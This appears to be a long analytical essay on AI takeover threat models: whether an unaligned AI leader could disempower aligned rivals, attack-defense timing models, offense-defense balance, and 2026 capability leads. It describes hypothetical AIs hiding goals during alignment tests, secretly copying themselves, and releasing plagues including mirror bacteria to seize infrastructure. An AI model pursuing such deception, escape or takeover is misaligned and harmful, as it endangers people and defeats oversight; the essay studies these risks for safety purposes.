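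Governments funded mainly by oil revenue are a partial precedent, since they depend less on taxing their citizens and can be less responsive to them. But they still need people to staff their armies and police, and an AI-run state might not.

The argument challenges Carlsmith's distinction between labor and values. The security guard in his example works for the parents because they can pay. People who no longer work could still pay their AI systems out of property or government support, but both depend on the state's protection. Kulveit and colleagues point out that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the government, which gains power over people who rely on it for income. In their milder outcome, people stay rich in absolute terms while their share of influence shrinks. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

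Both outcomes require AI to keep improving until it can replace people nearly everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming this uninterrupted progress. If progress stalled while armies and tax offices still needed people, people would keep much of their leverage.

Obedient systems can also do harm much sooner, by interfering with one another. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine three competing AI services that book restaurant tables in San Francisco. Each makes phantom bookings to secure tables for its users. The restaurants' own AI systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms raise prices to match the apparent demand. Hundreds of people go without dinner while tables stand empty, even though every system has done its job perfectly.

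Trivedi and colleagues blame the practice of training AI against a world that doesn't react to it. Once a system is in use, people, institutions and other AI systems adapt to it. The harder it exploits a pattern in their past behavior, the sooner they change that behavior. A system can therefore match its specification exactly, including the values specified, and still make things worse.

They also cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without explicitly communicating. In the restaurant case, all the diners lose from phantom bookings, so they would benefit if their systems followed a rule against making them. But here the sellers gain from high prices, so better cooperation among their systems would hurt buyers. Making each system more faithful to its own operator fixes neither problem.

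Trivedi and colleagues disagree with some people's expectation that competition will solve this problem by itself, because users will abandon systems that don't cooperate. They argue that competition leads to cooperation only when the parties deal with one another repeatedly, know whom they are dealing with, and can punish cheats before the damage builds up. AI systems often fail these conditions, since an operator can retrain a system or run it through a front that hides who is responsible. Trivedi and colleagues want developers to test systems among others that adapt, and to design rules and institutions along with the systems themselves. Their examples show that alignment doesn't guarantee good collective results, but showing that the results would be catastrophic takes something like Kulveit and colleagues' account of how people lose the power to correct them.

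### What could stop the decline

Assadi lists three things that could keep competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination among several powers, or a strong advantage for defense. If preventing an evolutionary future requires at least one of them, the chance of that future is at least the chance that none of them appears. Someone who gives each a 50 percent chance, assuming the ones before it have failed, should put the risk at 12.5 percent or more. At 80 percent each, the minimum is 0.8 percent.

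A government or coalition could tax or ban the faster-growing systems. In the example with a 20-point gap, taking a tenth of the unaligned systems' resources at the end of each year would cut their growth from 100 to 80 percent and keep each side's share of resources constant. The aligned side would have time to arrange this because it keeps more than 90 percent of all resources for over 22 years. But it would have to know which systems to tax, reach them in every country, and keep its own members from cheating. Kulveit and colleagues regard such limits mostly as stopgaps. The more value a limit gives up, the more companies gain by evading it, and countries that refuse to adopt it may end up with the strongest economies.

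Hendrycks suggests that AI systems could help with enforcement by forming a "Leviathan", a coalition of AI systems and people that restrains any member or outsider who tries to dominate. This would work only while no single agent is stronger than all the others combined, so the coalition would have to act before a fast-growing agent became that strong. The coalition could also turn against people.

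Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require some limits of this kind, at least on locust-like values, but he finds them frightening. An authority that can decide which minds may exist and how fast they may grow could become a tyranny or stop all progress. He compares such an authority to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him.

Strong defenses would let slow growers keep what they have without joining the race, even as their share shrinks. How long this lasts depends on how strong the defenses are. If one dollar of defense cancels ten dollars of attack, the aligned systems can hold out at most until their rivals have ten times their resources. With a 20-point gap, that happens about 22 years after the two sides have equal resources. The slow growers would also have to supply their own energy and other necessities, or be able to afford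 the fast growers' prices.

In space, distance might make defense much easier. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about this. A reader who commented on his talk put the chance that defense has the advantage there at about 80 percent, and estimated that leaving locusts unrestrained would reduce the future's expected value by about 20 percent.

Finally, aligned systems could grow as fast as their rivals if people postponed consumption. Aligned systems would grow 80 percent a year if, for example, they doubled their resources each year and people then consumed a tenth of the total, since 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. If people postponed all this consumption, the shares would stay at 99 to 1. Even if people consumed 19.8 units every year, a tenth of the 198 units available in the first year, the aligned share would never fall below 98.7 percent.

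This requires people to let their consumption lag far behind their wealth, perhaps for generations. Their AI systems must also keep the same goals throughout, so that they eventually spend the resources on people. Assadi thinks AI could make this easier, because AI systems need not age or die and could preserve complicated values indefinitely. The fastest way to grow must also be one that people can accept. If it involves cruelty or fraud, aligned systems will fall behind no matter how patient their owners are. Patience also doesn't help against a rival that gains speed by burning the resources it captures, because people who want to use those resources later can't burn them too.

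## Whether a lead becomes decisive

A difference in growth rates takes decades to overturn a majority, but a system with a head start could do it in weeks if it can disable the others before they are ready. In the ten-developer case, whether the nine aligned systems can safely let the tenth be the most capable depends on how large a lead it would need to do this.

Some people think almost any lead would be decisive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine". Its proponents expect AI systems to eventually do most or all AI research. Whoever has the system that is best at research would then improve fastest, and a small lead would grow until nobody could catch up. The leader would use its advantage to develop new weapons and could then neutralize every opponent at little cost. The paper cites the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner,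 who thinks a lead of mere months could be decisive. It also cites a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch.

### A race between attack and defense

A lead might be decisive even if it never grows. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show this with their Lag-Attack-Defense model, which has two power-seeking AI systems, a leader and a follower. Each goes through a "takeoff", which ends when the system pursues its goals on its own and can plan an attack or a defense. After its takeoff, the leader prepares an attack that would permanently disempower any rival without a defense. The follower starts preparing a defense as soon as its own takeoff ends, and a finished defense stops the attack.

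Let *T* be the length of the takeoff, *A* the time needed to prepare an attack, *D* the time needed to prepare a defense, and *L* the lag. The leader can strike at time *T* + *A*, and the follower is safe from time *L* + *T* + *D*. The leader therefore wins, and the world becomes unipolar, if

*A* < *L* + *D*.

The takeoff time cancels out of the formula if both systems take equally long, so it doesn't matter here whether a takeoff lasts a day or ten years. The formula also favors the leader. A follower that can build a defense exactly as fast as the leader can build an attack still loses, because it starts later.

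Nobody knows these times exactly, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each as a normally distributed quantity, with an average and a standard deviation that measures the uncertainty. The leader wins if *L* + *D* − *A* is above zero. In one of their examples, the lag averages 60 days, an attack 6 and a defense 3, with standard deviations of 3, 1 and 1. (They give no unit, but days are a natural reading.) Then *L* + *D* − *A* has an average of 60 + 3 − 6 = 57 and a standard deviation of

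√(3² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 3.3.

Zero is 17 standard deviations below the average, so the leader is practically certain to win.

In the other example, the lag averages 15 days, an attack 30 and a defense 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. The lag plus the defense time minus the attack time now averages 15 + 3 − 30 = −12 days, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 3² + 1²) ≈ 4.4. The leader wins only if this total is above zero, which is about 2.75 standard deviations above the average and has a probability of about 0.003.

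Changing only the lag in this second example shows how suddenly the odds can turn:

| Average lag in days | Chance that the leader wins |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.3% |
| 20 | 5% |
| 25 | 32% |
| 30 | 75% |
| 35 | 97% |

Less than three weeks of extra lead takes an attack from almost certain failure to almost certain success. But the change is this abrupt only because the standard deviations are so small. If all three were twice as large, the leader's chance of success at a lag of 15 days would be about 8 percent instead of 0.3 percent. Nobody today can estimate to within a few days how long a superintelligent attack would take to prepare.

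Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also offer a cruder method that needs only a guess at whether the lag, the attack or the defense will take longest. The leader is sure to win if either the lag or the defense takes longer than the attack. Someone who expects a lag of months, but attacks and defenses that take days, might put the chance of this at 92 percent, and the chance of a unipolar world would then be at least that high.

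### If the leader is aligned

Suppose the leader is aligned and spends its head start on defense. Its defense is ready at time *T* + *D*, and an unaligned follower can attack at time *L* + *T* + *A*. The follower's attack succeeds only if

*L* + *A* < *D*.

Together, the two formulas give an answer to whether the aligned system must be the most capable:

| | Aligned system leads | Unaligned system leads |
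|---|---|---|
| Defense is quicker to prepare than attack | The aligned system is safe with any lead | The aligned system is safe if it trails by less than *A* − *D* |
| Attack is quicker to prepare than defense | The aligned system is safe only if it leads by more than *D* − *A* | The unaligned system wins with any lead |

If an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defense takes 3, an aligned system can be up to 27 days behind an unaligned one and still protect itself. If an attack takes 20 days and a defense takes 50, the aligned system must be more than 30 days ahead. With a 15-day lead, it would lose to the less capable unaligned system, because the attack would be ready on day 35 and the defense on day 50.

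Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest giving defense a head start before the takeoff, for example by developing automated tools that find and repair software flaws. If people had already done 35 of the 50 days' work, an aligned system could finish the remaining 15 before a 20-day attack was complete, even if it started a few days after the attacker.

In the model, a defense protects the AI system that builds it, which leaves an important gap when the goal is restraint. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a conflict between AI and people would be more like an ordinary war, which their formulas don't describe. An aligned system could make its own software perfectly secure and still fail to protect its operators from a plague. A successful defense also leaves the unaligned system running. An aligned leader could disable the follower instead, which would be a small-scale pivotal act if it also stopped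 later developers.

A leader's task is harder when it has many rivals. An unaligned system with nine rivals has to defeat all of them before any of them is ready, and it has to divide its effort among nine attacks. If it had a 90 percent chance of defeating each one, and the results were independent, its chance of defeating all nine would be 0.9⁹, or about 39 percent. But if the nine run on the same cloud servers or use the same operating system, one flaw could expose them all, and the leader's chance could stay close to 90 percent.

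A system may also not know that it is ahead. Suppose the lag is 60 days, an attack takes 20 days and a defense takes 30. A system that is certain it leads can expect to win. If it thinks it has an even chance of being behind, it must assume that its attack has a 50% chance of failing, and that a more advanced rival may strike while it is preparing to attack and has no defense. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest making AI systems less certain of their rivals' capabilities. In Fearon's theory, poor information causes wars, but that theory assumes rivals can bargain, and the AI systems Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider can't. If bargaining is possible, secrecy could prevent a settlement as easily as an attack.

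### Whether a lead grows

In the simple model, an attack's success does not depend on how much more capable the attacker is. Bostrom had argued that the size of the capability gap does matter, using an example that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss. One project starts its takeoff six months before the next. Each needs nine months to reach the point where the AI drives most of its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore becomes a strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches that point. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of the takeoff would matter if the chance of winning depended on relative capability.

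If both systems double in capability every *d* months and the follower is *L* months behind, the leader is

2^(*L*/*d*)

times as capable. This is why a three-month lag matters little if capability doubles every year and enormously if it doubles every week. For self-improvement to make a small lead decisive, the doubling time must be much shorter than the lag.

Today's methods make very short doubling times difficult. Training a new large model often takes months, so a developer that is six months ahead may be only one or two generations ahead. AI systems that improve by designing and training successors would face the same delay, plus the time needed to build data centers and power stations. They could improve faster if they learned new skills while in use, or rewrote the software around the model without retraining it.

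The leader keeps the same multiple of its rival's capability only if both grow exponentially. That requires capability to pay off in further improvement at a constant rate. Let *C* be capability and suppose it grows at the rate

d*C*/d*t* = *kC*^*r*,

where *k* is a constant and *r* measures how much a more capable system speeds up its own improvement. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is ½, capability grows with the square of time. A follower that starts three months late then has a quarter of the leader's capability when the leader has been going for six months, but 77 percent after two years. If *r* is 2, capability rises toward infinity at a particular date. A leader three months ahead is four times as capable as its rival one month before its own date and about 90 times as capable one day before. Physical limits would stop the growth before then, but possibly too late to help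 the follower.

Nobody has measured *r* for AI systems that improve themselves. Past training gives some reason to expect diminishing returns, since each equal reduction in a language model's prediction errors has required multiplying the resources used. This evidence can't rule out the possibility that a future system will discover a much better method.

Faster progress means that a lead of a given length contains more new technology, but it also shortens leads. Suppose that since the Industrial Revolution, a country with technology 30 years ahead of its rivals' could have conquered them. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between four months and three years would contain as much new technology. Leads of that length are common. Now suppose a developer has 100 secret discoveries and everyone else makes 100 a year, so it is a year ahead. If the others start to make 1,000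 a year and it still has only 100 secrets, its lead falls to about five weeks. It would need 1,000 secrets to stay a year ahead.

For its lead to become decisive, a developer must make a large share of the world's discoveries itself and keep them secret. A developer that gets nine-tenths of its ideas from published research gains little on rivals who read the same papers. Spies and departing employees can take the discoveries it makes itself. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

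Rendall and colleagues also cite doubts that a lead in AI would translate quickly into power, since even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. Some analysts worry that a superintelligence could locate an enemy's nuclear submarines or build a missile defense that nothing gets through, but Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such plans and would be hard even for a superintelligence to overcome. If he is right, a leader might have much better AI for years without being able to disarm a nuclear power. Winning elections, buying up the world's chips and outbidding every rival for staff are also slow. A developer with a lead of a few months would probably need a faster method, such as sabotaging its competitors' training runs over the internet.

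Rivals can also combine against a leader. If the nine aligned systems in the ten-developer case are each slightly weaker than the tenth, they could get far ahead of it by pooling their computers and research. Countries have often been slow to form such alliances, though, and the second- through tenth-strongest states have rarely united against the strongest.

### Dominance without a sudden jump

An AI may not need to be better than its rivals at everything to gain a decisive advantage. Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff*, points out that a "hard takeoff", in which an AI becomes vastly superhuman in a short time, would be enough but isn't necessary. An AI needs only a means of attack that overpowers the corresponding defense, plus enough other skills to survive the aftermath. In his example, an AI with moderate skill in logistics and production gets far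 enough ahead in biological warfare to release plagues that defenders can't stop. It then uses legally purchased drone factories to build infrastructure and take over the facilities that people have abandoned.

This makes slow progress less reassuring, because even if returns to general intelligence diminish, a system could gain a small but decisive advantage in one field. So the lag in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's formula may differ between kinds of attack, and an aligned system with the best overall abilities could still be behind in the field a particular attack relies on.

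Sotala also argues that an AI's values affect how capable it has to be to remove a threat. An AI like Bostrom's pi machine may be willing to destroy civilization to do so. One that values the happiness of people now alive has to find a less destructive method, which may require more sophisticated abilities. (An AI that values happiness in general might kill everyone and create happy people in simulations.) An aligned system therefore needs a larger lead to disable its rivals than an unaligned one. Suppose an indiscriminate attack takes 30 days to prepare and one that spares bystanders takes 90. If the lag is 60 days and the defense time is 10, the leader has 70 days to act. An unaligned leader can disable its rival in that time, but an aligned one can't.

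An AI that destroys human civilization has to be able to operate without it. If people run the power stations, killing them also cuts off the AI's electricity. Sotala expects this dependence to hold an AI back until it can rebuild what it needs or attack precisely enough to spare it. An AI that expects people to destroy it soon might take the risk anyway. In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Vadim Kosoy wrote that this protection will weaken over time, because automation makes infrastructure less dependent on people and gives an AI more systems to attack.

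### How much intelligence is worth

So far, the only advantage in these calculations has been time. But the nine aligned systems also have more computers, money and machines than the tenth, which might make up for their lower intelligence. Tyre's argument for preventing rivals depended partly on whether conflict favors the more intelligent side. A more precise question is how many extra resources it takes to offset a given gap in intelligence.

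Whether a lead in intelligence becomes decisive depends on the contest. In a model of combat that the engineer Frederick Lanchester developed during the First World War, every machine can fire at any enemy machine, and a fleet's strength is the effectiveness of each machine multiplied by the *square* of their number. If two AI systems command fleets of drones in such a contest, and better tactics make one side's drones 50 percent more effective, the other side can compensate with about 22 percent more drones, since 1.22² is about 1.5. A side with nine times as many drones wins unless each enemy drone is more than 81 times as effective, so it could win even against a much more intelligent system.

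Having more drones matters much less if the nine have to spread theirs over 20 possible targets while the tenth can send all of its drones to one. In some contests, greater numbers may not help at all. A thousand mediocre chemists might never find the compound that one brilliant chemist finds, and extra drones don't protect an army against a flaw in its own software.

Chess gives a rough measure of how much material skill can make up for, because a stronger player can start with fewer pieces. Versions of the engine Leela Chess Zero that specialize in playing without one of their knights have beaten grandmasters in fast games. By the usual count, each side starts with 39 points of material, excluding the king, and a knight is worth 3, so the engine's enormous advantage in skill offsets a deficit of about 8 percent. A queen is worth 9 points, or 23 percent, and a grandmaster with an extra queen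 and enough time to think should usually win.

Intelligence might matter less in war than in chess, because fuel shortages and bad weather can also decide battles. Or it might matter more, because a superintelligence might do the equivalent of inventing a new piece, hiding one, or persuading its opponent to resign, none of which a chess engine can do. The grandmaster also plays without a computer, whereas the nine would have AI systems nearly as good as the tenth's. An engine slightly weaker than Leela would almost always beat it if given an extra knight.

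As Tyre pointed out, an attacker can choose where to fight, so the tenth system would look for a contest in which numbers matter less. If it found none, it could use its intelligence to earn money and buy more machines, and attack only once it had more of both. This would take months or years, giving the nine more time to notice.

### Leads at the end of 2026

The best public data on leads come from the research group Epoch AI, whose Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into a single score. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the top score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest run, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. This suggests a close race, in which the second developer has time to prepare a defense unless attacks are very quick. These figures for single models slightly understate how long a company can lead, because a company's new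 model may overtake its own previous one.

The top scores have stayed close in 2026. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports 166 points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In Epoch's data, the best score rose from 150.0 in August 2025 to 161.3 in April 2026, or about 1.3 points a month. At that pace, OpenAI's two-point lead equaled about six weeks of progress. Both companies have since released stronger models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which now have the two highest scores.

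Which company leads also depends on the subject. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics tests but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. A system that is behind overall might therefore be ahead in skills useful for hacking, the kind of narrow advantage Sotala describes.

A model can also score high on tests without having the power to defeat anyone. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested these two models and four others on actual tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. This is evidence against any public model having a decisive advantage today, but it provides little evidence about models a year from now.

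Models with *open weights*, which anyone can download and run, show how far behind the rest of the world is. In June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which scored 152.7. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.4 in November 2025, so open models were about seven months behind the best closed ones. The margin of error for GLM-5.2 runs from roughly four points below its score to seven points above.

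A lag of about seven months gives the developers of closed models that long to prepare for what a careless or malicious group could do with a downloaded open model. They are safe, by the formula for an aligned leader, if they can build a defense in less than seven months plus the time an attack takes. But if one of the leading closed models is unaligned, everyone who depends on open models is seven months behind it. They would lose, under Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's assumptions, to any attack that takes less than seven months to prepare.

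Progress has also sped up, so each month of lag now means a larger gap in capability. According to Epoch AI, the best score began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time developers started relying more on reinforcement learning and on models that reason at length before answering.

Progress seems to have accelerated further at Anthropic, one of the leading companies. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise METR. METR guesses that AI is responsible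 for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

This is the clearest evidence so far that AI speeds up its own development, as the dominance doctrine requires. At double the pace, a three-month lead contains six months' worth of progress at the old rate. That is far from capability doubling every week, and the speedup makes a lead decisive only if rivals don't speed up as much. METR estimates that progress has accelerated by a factor of 1.4 across all developers' models and 1.9 for Anthropic's alone. If both figures were right, Anthropic would gain about half a year's worth of old-rate progress on the field every year. But METR says that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. The difference is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic is extending its lead.

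In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the review, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that this information could accelerate other developers. If so, Anthropic has discoveries that its competitors lack and is trying to keep them secret, which a developer must do to stop its lead from shrinking as progress speeds up.

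The prediction in Anthropic's pitch to investors has not come true so far. Anthropic's best public model and OpenAI's are close in capability, and open models were only months behind in the summer. But the prediction was about the generations after the models of 2025 and 2026, so it is too early to call it wrong.

Public scores may also give a poor picture of who leads. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. If so, anyone with only public models is further behind than the index suggests, including most of the people who would have to defend hospitals, banks and power grids. Either company's lead over the other could also be larger or smaller than the published scores suggest. That uncertainty might discourage an unaligned system from attacking, since it couldn't be sure it was ahead. It also means that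 if the most capable system were unaligned, the developers of the other nine might not know which system to watch.

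## Whether attack beats defense

How long a lead a system needs depends on how long attacks and defenses take to prepare, which varies by field. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw overnight, while a vaccine against a new disease takes months at best.

An offense-defense balance exists only for a particular aim, a particular form of conflict and particular opponents, so Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, sometimes prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance instead of "the" balance. Most writers who discuss how "the" balance has changed over the centuries mean how hard it was for European states to capture one another's territory, which reveals little about attacks on a power grid. An online essay, *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, argues that technologies don't inherently favor offense or defense and that their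 effects depend mostly on strategy and geopolitics. Even a missile shield can make war more likely, because a rival may fear losing its ability to retaliate.

### One weak front

Tyre expects attack to win mainly because an attacker can choose the worst-defended front. In July 2025 the Existential Risks Observatory, a nonprofit, described the same idea as a "single domain theorem": if an attacker can win in one field, and winning there is enough for a takeover, the defender's strength in every other field is useless.

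The Observatory contrasts this with the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, in which several imperfect defenses overlap and each covers holes in the others. If three independent layers each stop 90 percent of attacks, one attack in a thousand gets through, compared with one in ten on a route with a single layer. In the Observatory's invented example, an AI passes its alignment tests while hiding an unwanted goal, then secretly copies parts of itself onto other machines. Security software and network monitoring detect the copying, and people shut the system down. The later layers make up for the failed test because the AI has to get past all of them.

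The theorem's second condition is that winning in the one field is enough for a takeover, but one weapon rarely decides a real war. A reader of Tyre's essay pointed out that Russia could choose how to attack Ukraine and still failed to crush it. German submarines severely restricted Allied shipping in the First World War, but winning in the Atlantic would not have won the war elsewhere. Defenders also tend to catch up, as the Allies did when their merchant ships began sailing in convoys.

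Tyre is unsure how much weight to give the Ukrainian example. He notes that attackers usually want to take over what their victims have. Russia could destroy Ukraine with nuclear weapons, so its failure to conquer the country doesn't show that Ukraine could survive an enemy that wanted to destroy it. The example is therefore more reassuring about an AI that needs a working economy than about one that wants to remove every possible competitor. Tyre also suspects that history gives a biased sample, because very one-sided conflicts are short or never start.

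The death rate from war shows no clear long-run trend despite enormous changes in weapons, which some people find reassuring. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* argues that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance between attack and defense. Under Fearon's theory, for example, if attack becomes easier, the weaker side may accept worse terms instead of fighting, which would avoid deaths.

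An illustration with invented numbers shows how much the attacker's choice could cost the nine. Let *s* be the aligned side's share of all resources, and suppose it must spend *r* units to cancel each unit of attack. There are *k* fronts. The defender has to divide its resources among them in advance, while the attacker can put everything into one. The aligned side holds every front only if

*s* / (1 − *s*) ≥ *k* × *r*.

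If the aligned side has 90 percent of the resources, the left side of the inequality is 9. When *r* is 2, the aligned side can hold four fronts, which require 8, but not five, which require 10. The table gives the share of resources the aligned side would need in other cases.

| Fronts to cover | Defense costs half as much as attack | Defense costs twice as much | Defense costs 20 times as much |
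|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 67% | 95% |
| 4 | 67% | 89% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 71% | 91% | 99.0% |
| 20 | 91% | 97.6% | 99.8% |

If the fronts have different ratios, the total defense needed for each unit of attack is the sum of those ratios. Four fronts with a ratio of 2 and a fifth with a ratio of 20 require 28 units of defense for each unit of attack, or about 97 percent of all resources. The fifth front accounts for 20 of those 28 units, so a defender would gain most by making that front easier to defend.

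The rule is harsh because it assumes the defender has no warning. Garfinkel and Dafoe recount that before the Normandy landings of 1944, a long Allied disinformation campaign made the German army spread its forces over many possible landing sites. If the nine could see where the attack was coming and move their resources in time, they would need only *r* units for each unit of attack, however many fronts there were, and could hold at any ratio up to 9. Watching the tenth system closely might therefore take fewer resources than fortifying everything it could attack, provided the law lets the defenders act on what they see.

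### When both sides spend more

The ratio *r* can change as a conflict grows. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a country that builds a wall along its border. A wall along half the border does little good, because the attacker can go around it. Doubling the budget closes the gap and much more than doubles the protection. The Maginot Line, France's fortifications before the Second World War, didn't extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany's successful invasion plan depended on that gap.

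Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in software. Suppose a system contains *N* flaws that nobody has found yet. An attacker has the capacity to find *A* of them and the defender *D*, each at random, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The number of flaws that the attacker can expect to find and the defender to miss is

min(*N*, *A*) × [*N* − min(*N*, *D*)] / *N*,

where min means the smaller of the two numbers. Suppose there are 100 flaws and both sides search equally hard. If each finds 10, the attacker can expect 9 that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. The number falls back to 9 when each finds 90, and to zero when each finds them all. Better tools for both sides thus help the attacker until the defender is finding half the flaws, and help the defender after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this "offensive-then-defensive scaling".

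The dangerous stretch is much milder when the aligned systems have greater resources. If the nine aligned systems search nine times as hard as the tenth, the tenth can expect to have at most about three usable flaws out of the 100 at any point. By the time it can find twelve, the nine have found all 100. But a single flaw in the right place may be enough, so the nine still have to find nearly all of the flaws.

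Defense wins in the long run only if defenders can eventually cover every point of attack, and if full coverage of a point really stops attacks there. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defense meets the first condition, since interceptors sometimes miss and too many of them would get in one another's way. In a standard model, the expected number of hits is

*Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*),

where *A* is the number of missiles, *D* the number of interceptors, *P* the chance that an interceptor destroys its missile, and *Q* the chance that a surviving missile hits its target. Suppose *P* is one half, *Q* is 1, and the defender fires nine interceptors at each missile. One missile in 512 gets through. An attack with ten missiles will almost certainly fail, but an attack with a thousand can be expected to hit about twice. If each missile could destroy a city, an aligned majority would become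 less safe as both arsenals grew, even if it kept nine-tenths of the weapons.

The software result also depends on two simplifying assumptions by Garfinkel and Dafoe. The first is that no new flaws appear during the search. In practice, defenders become safe only if they find flaws faster than programmers and AI systems add them. The second is that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides use similar tools, they will find many of the same flaws, which favors the defender, who can repair the shared flaws.

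### The dispute over mirror bacteria

Biology may be the field where defense is hardest for an aligned majority of AI systems. In a 2025 comment on Barak's essay on AI safety, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tested the case for such a majority using the example of mirror bacteria. These are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Greenblatt chose them as the clearest public example of a biological threat that might come close to ending humanity, and he suspected that easier ones exist.

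Greenblatt guessed that about 50 experts trying to cause as much harm as possible could in principle create such a weapon if nobody stopped them, and that it would probably kill most people. Another commenter thought the project was too hard and that people would eventually find countermeasures. Greenblatt replied that he was imagining ten years of well-funded work, and that superhuman AI might need less time.

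Barak said that he was no expert in biology and knew little about mirror bacteria. He based his reply, in which 5,000 defenders prepare against the 50 attackers, on the more general claim that the advantage of attack can't be infinite. He added that the advantage isn't constant either, since killing 99 percent of people might be at least ten times as hard as killing 90 percent. Lockdowns and gas masks could also give experts time to work on a solution.

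Greenblatt accepted that the ratio was neither infinite nor constant, but thought Barak's numbers were too hopeful. He found it plausible that even 5,000 experts couldn't keep deaths below 30 percent. For an attack that kills 90 percent of people, he thought the defender might need well over 100 times the attacker's effort during some intermediate period of technological development. Keeping people indoors wouldn't help much, and medicines might keep them alive for a while but wouldn't save crops and other large plants. In the illustration above, a defender facing a ratio of 100 on a single front would need 99 percent of all resources, and the nine have only 90 percent.

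They also disagreed about how quickly an attack gets harder as it gets larger. Greenblatt thought that killing 99 percent of people was about twice as hard as killing 90 percent, not ten times as hard. He pointed out that an AI wouldn't have to kill everyone to take over. If it controlled 0.1 percent of the world's resources and destroyed 99.95 percent of everyone else's, it would own about twice as much as all the survivors together. Barak agreed that a defense that lost 90 percent of humanity wouldn't be very reassuring. He had only meant that the last part of the damage takes the most effort, and he wasn't sure that intelligence was the limiting factor for either side in biology.

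Greenblatt conceded that people could potentially win a war against a rogue AI, even one substantially more capable than humans. He guessed that defense isn't at much of a disadvantage at the limit of technology, though it might require something as extreme as everyone living inside a high-security laboratory. He also allowed that American intelligence agencies might find it fairly easy to stop a mirror bacteria project if they tried.

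That concession shifts the problem from surviving the weapon to noticing the people or systems building it, which fits Barak's view that detection matters more than prevention. The danger remains, because the defenders would have to notice every such project in time. Both men were guessing at the ratios, and they disagree mainly about how bad the intermediate period would be.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

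Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggested giving defense a head start in computer security with tools that find and repair software flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic tried something similar with Project Glasswing. It gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws, and withheld the model from the public. According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, the partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By October, it had merged its programs for defenders into three tiers (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, 2026).

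The models found flaws quickly. Anthropic's May 2026 update, *Project Glasswing*, reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding flaws, rose from under 20 percent at the beginning of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026.

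Repairs were much slower, above all in open-source software, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had repaired 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found the data fishy, objecting that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic explained that many reports were only weeks old and that some repairs go unannounced, but admitted that it was adding work to an overloaded system.

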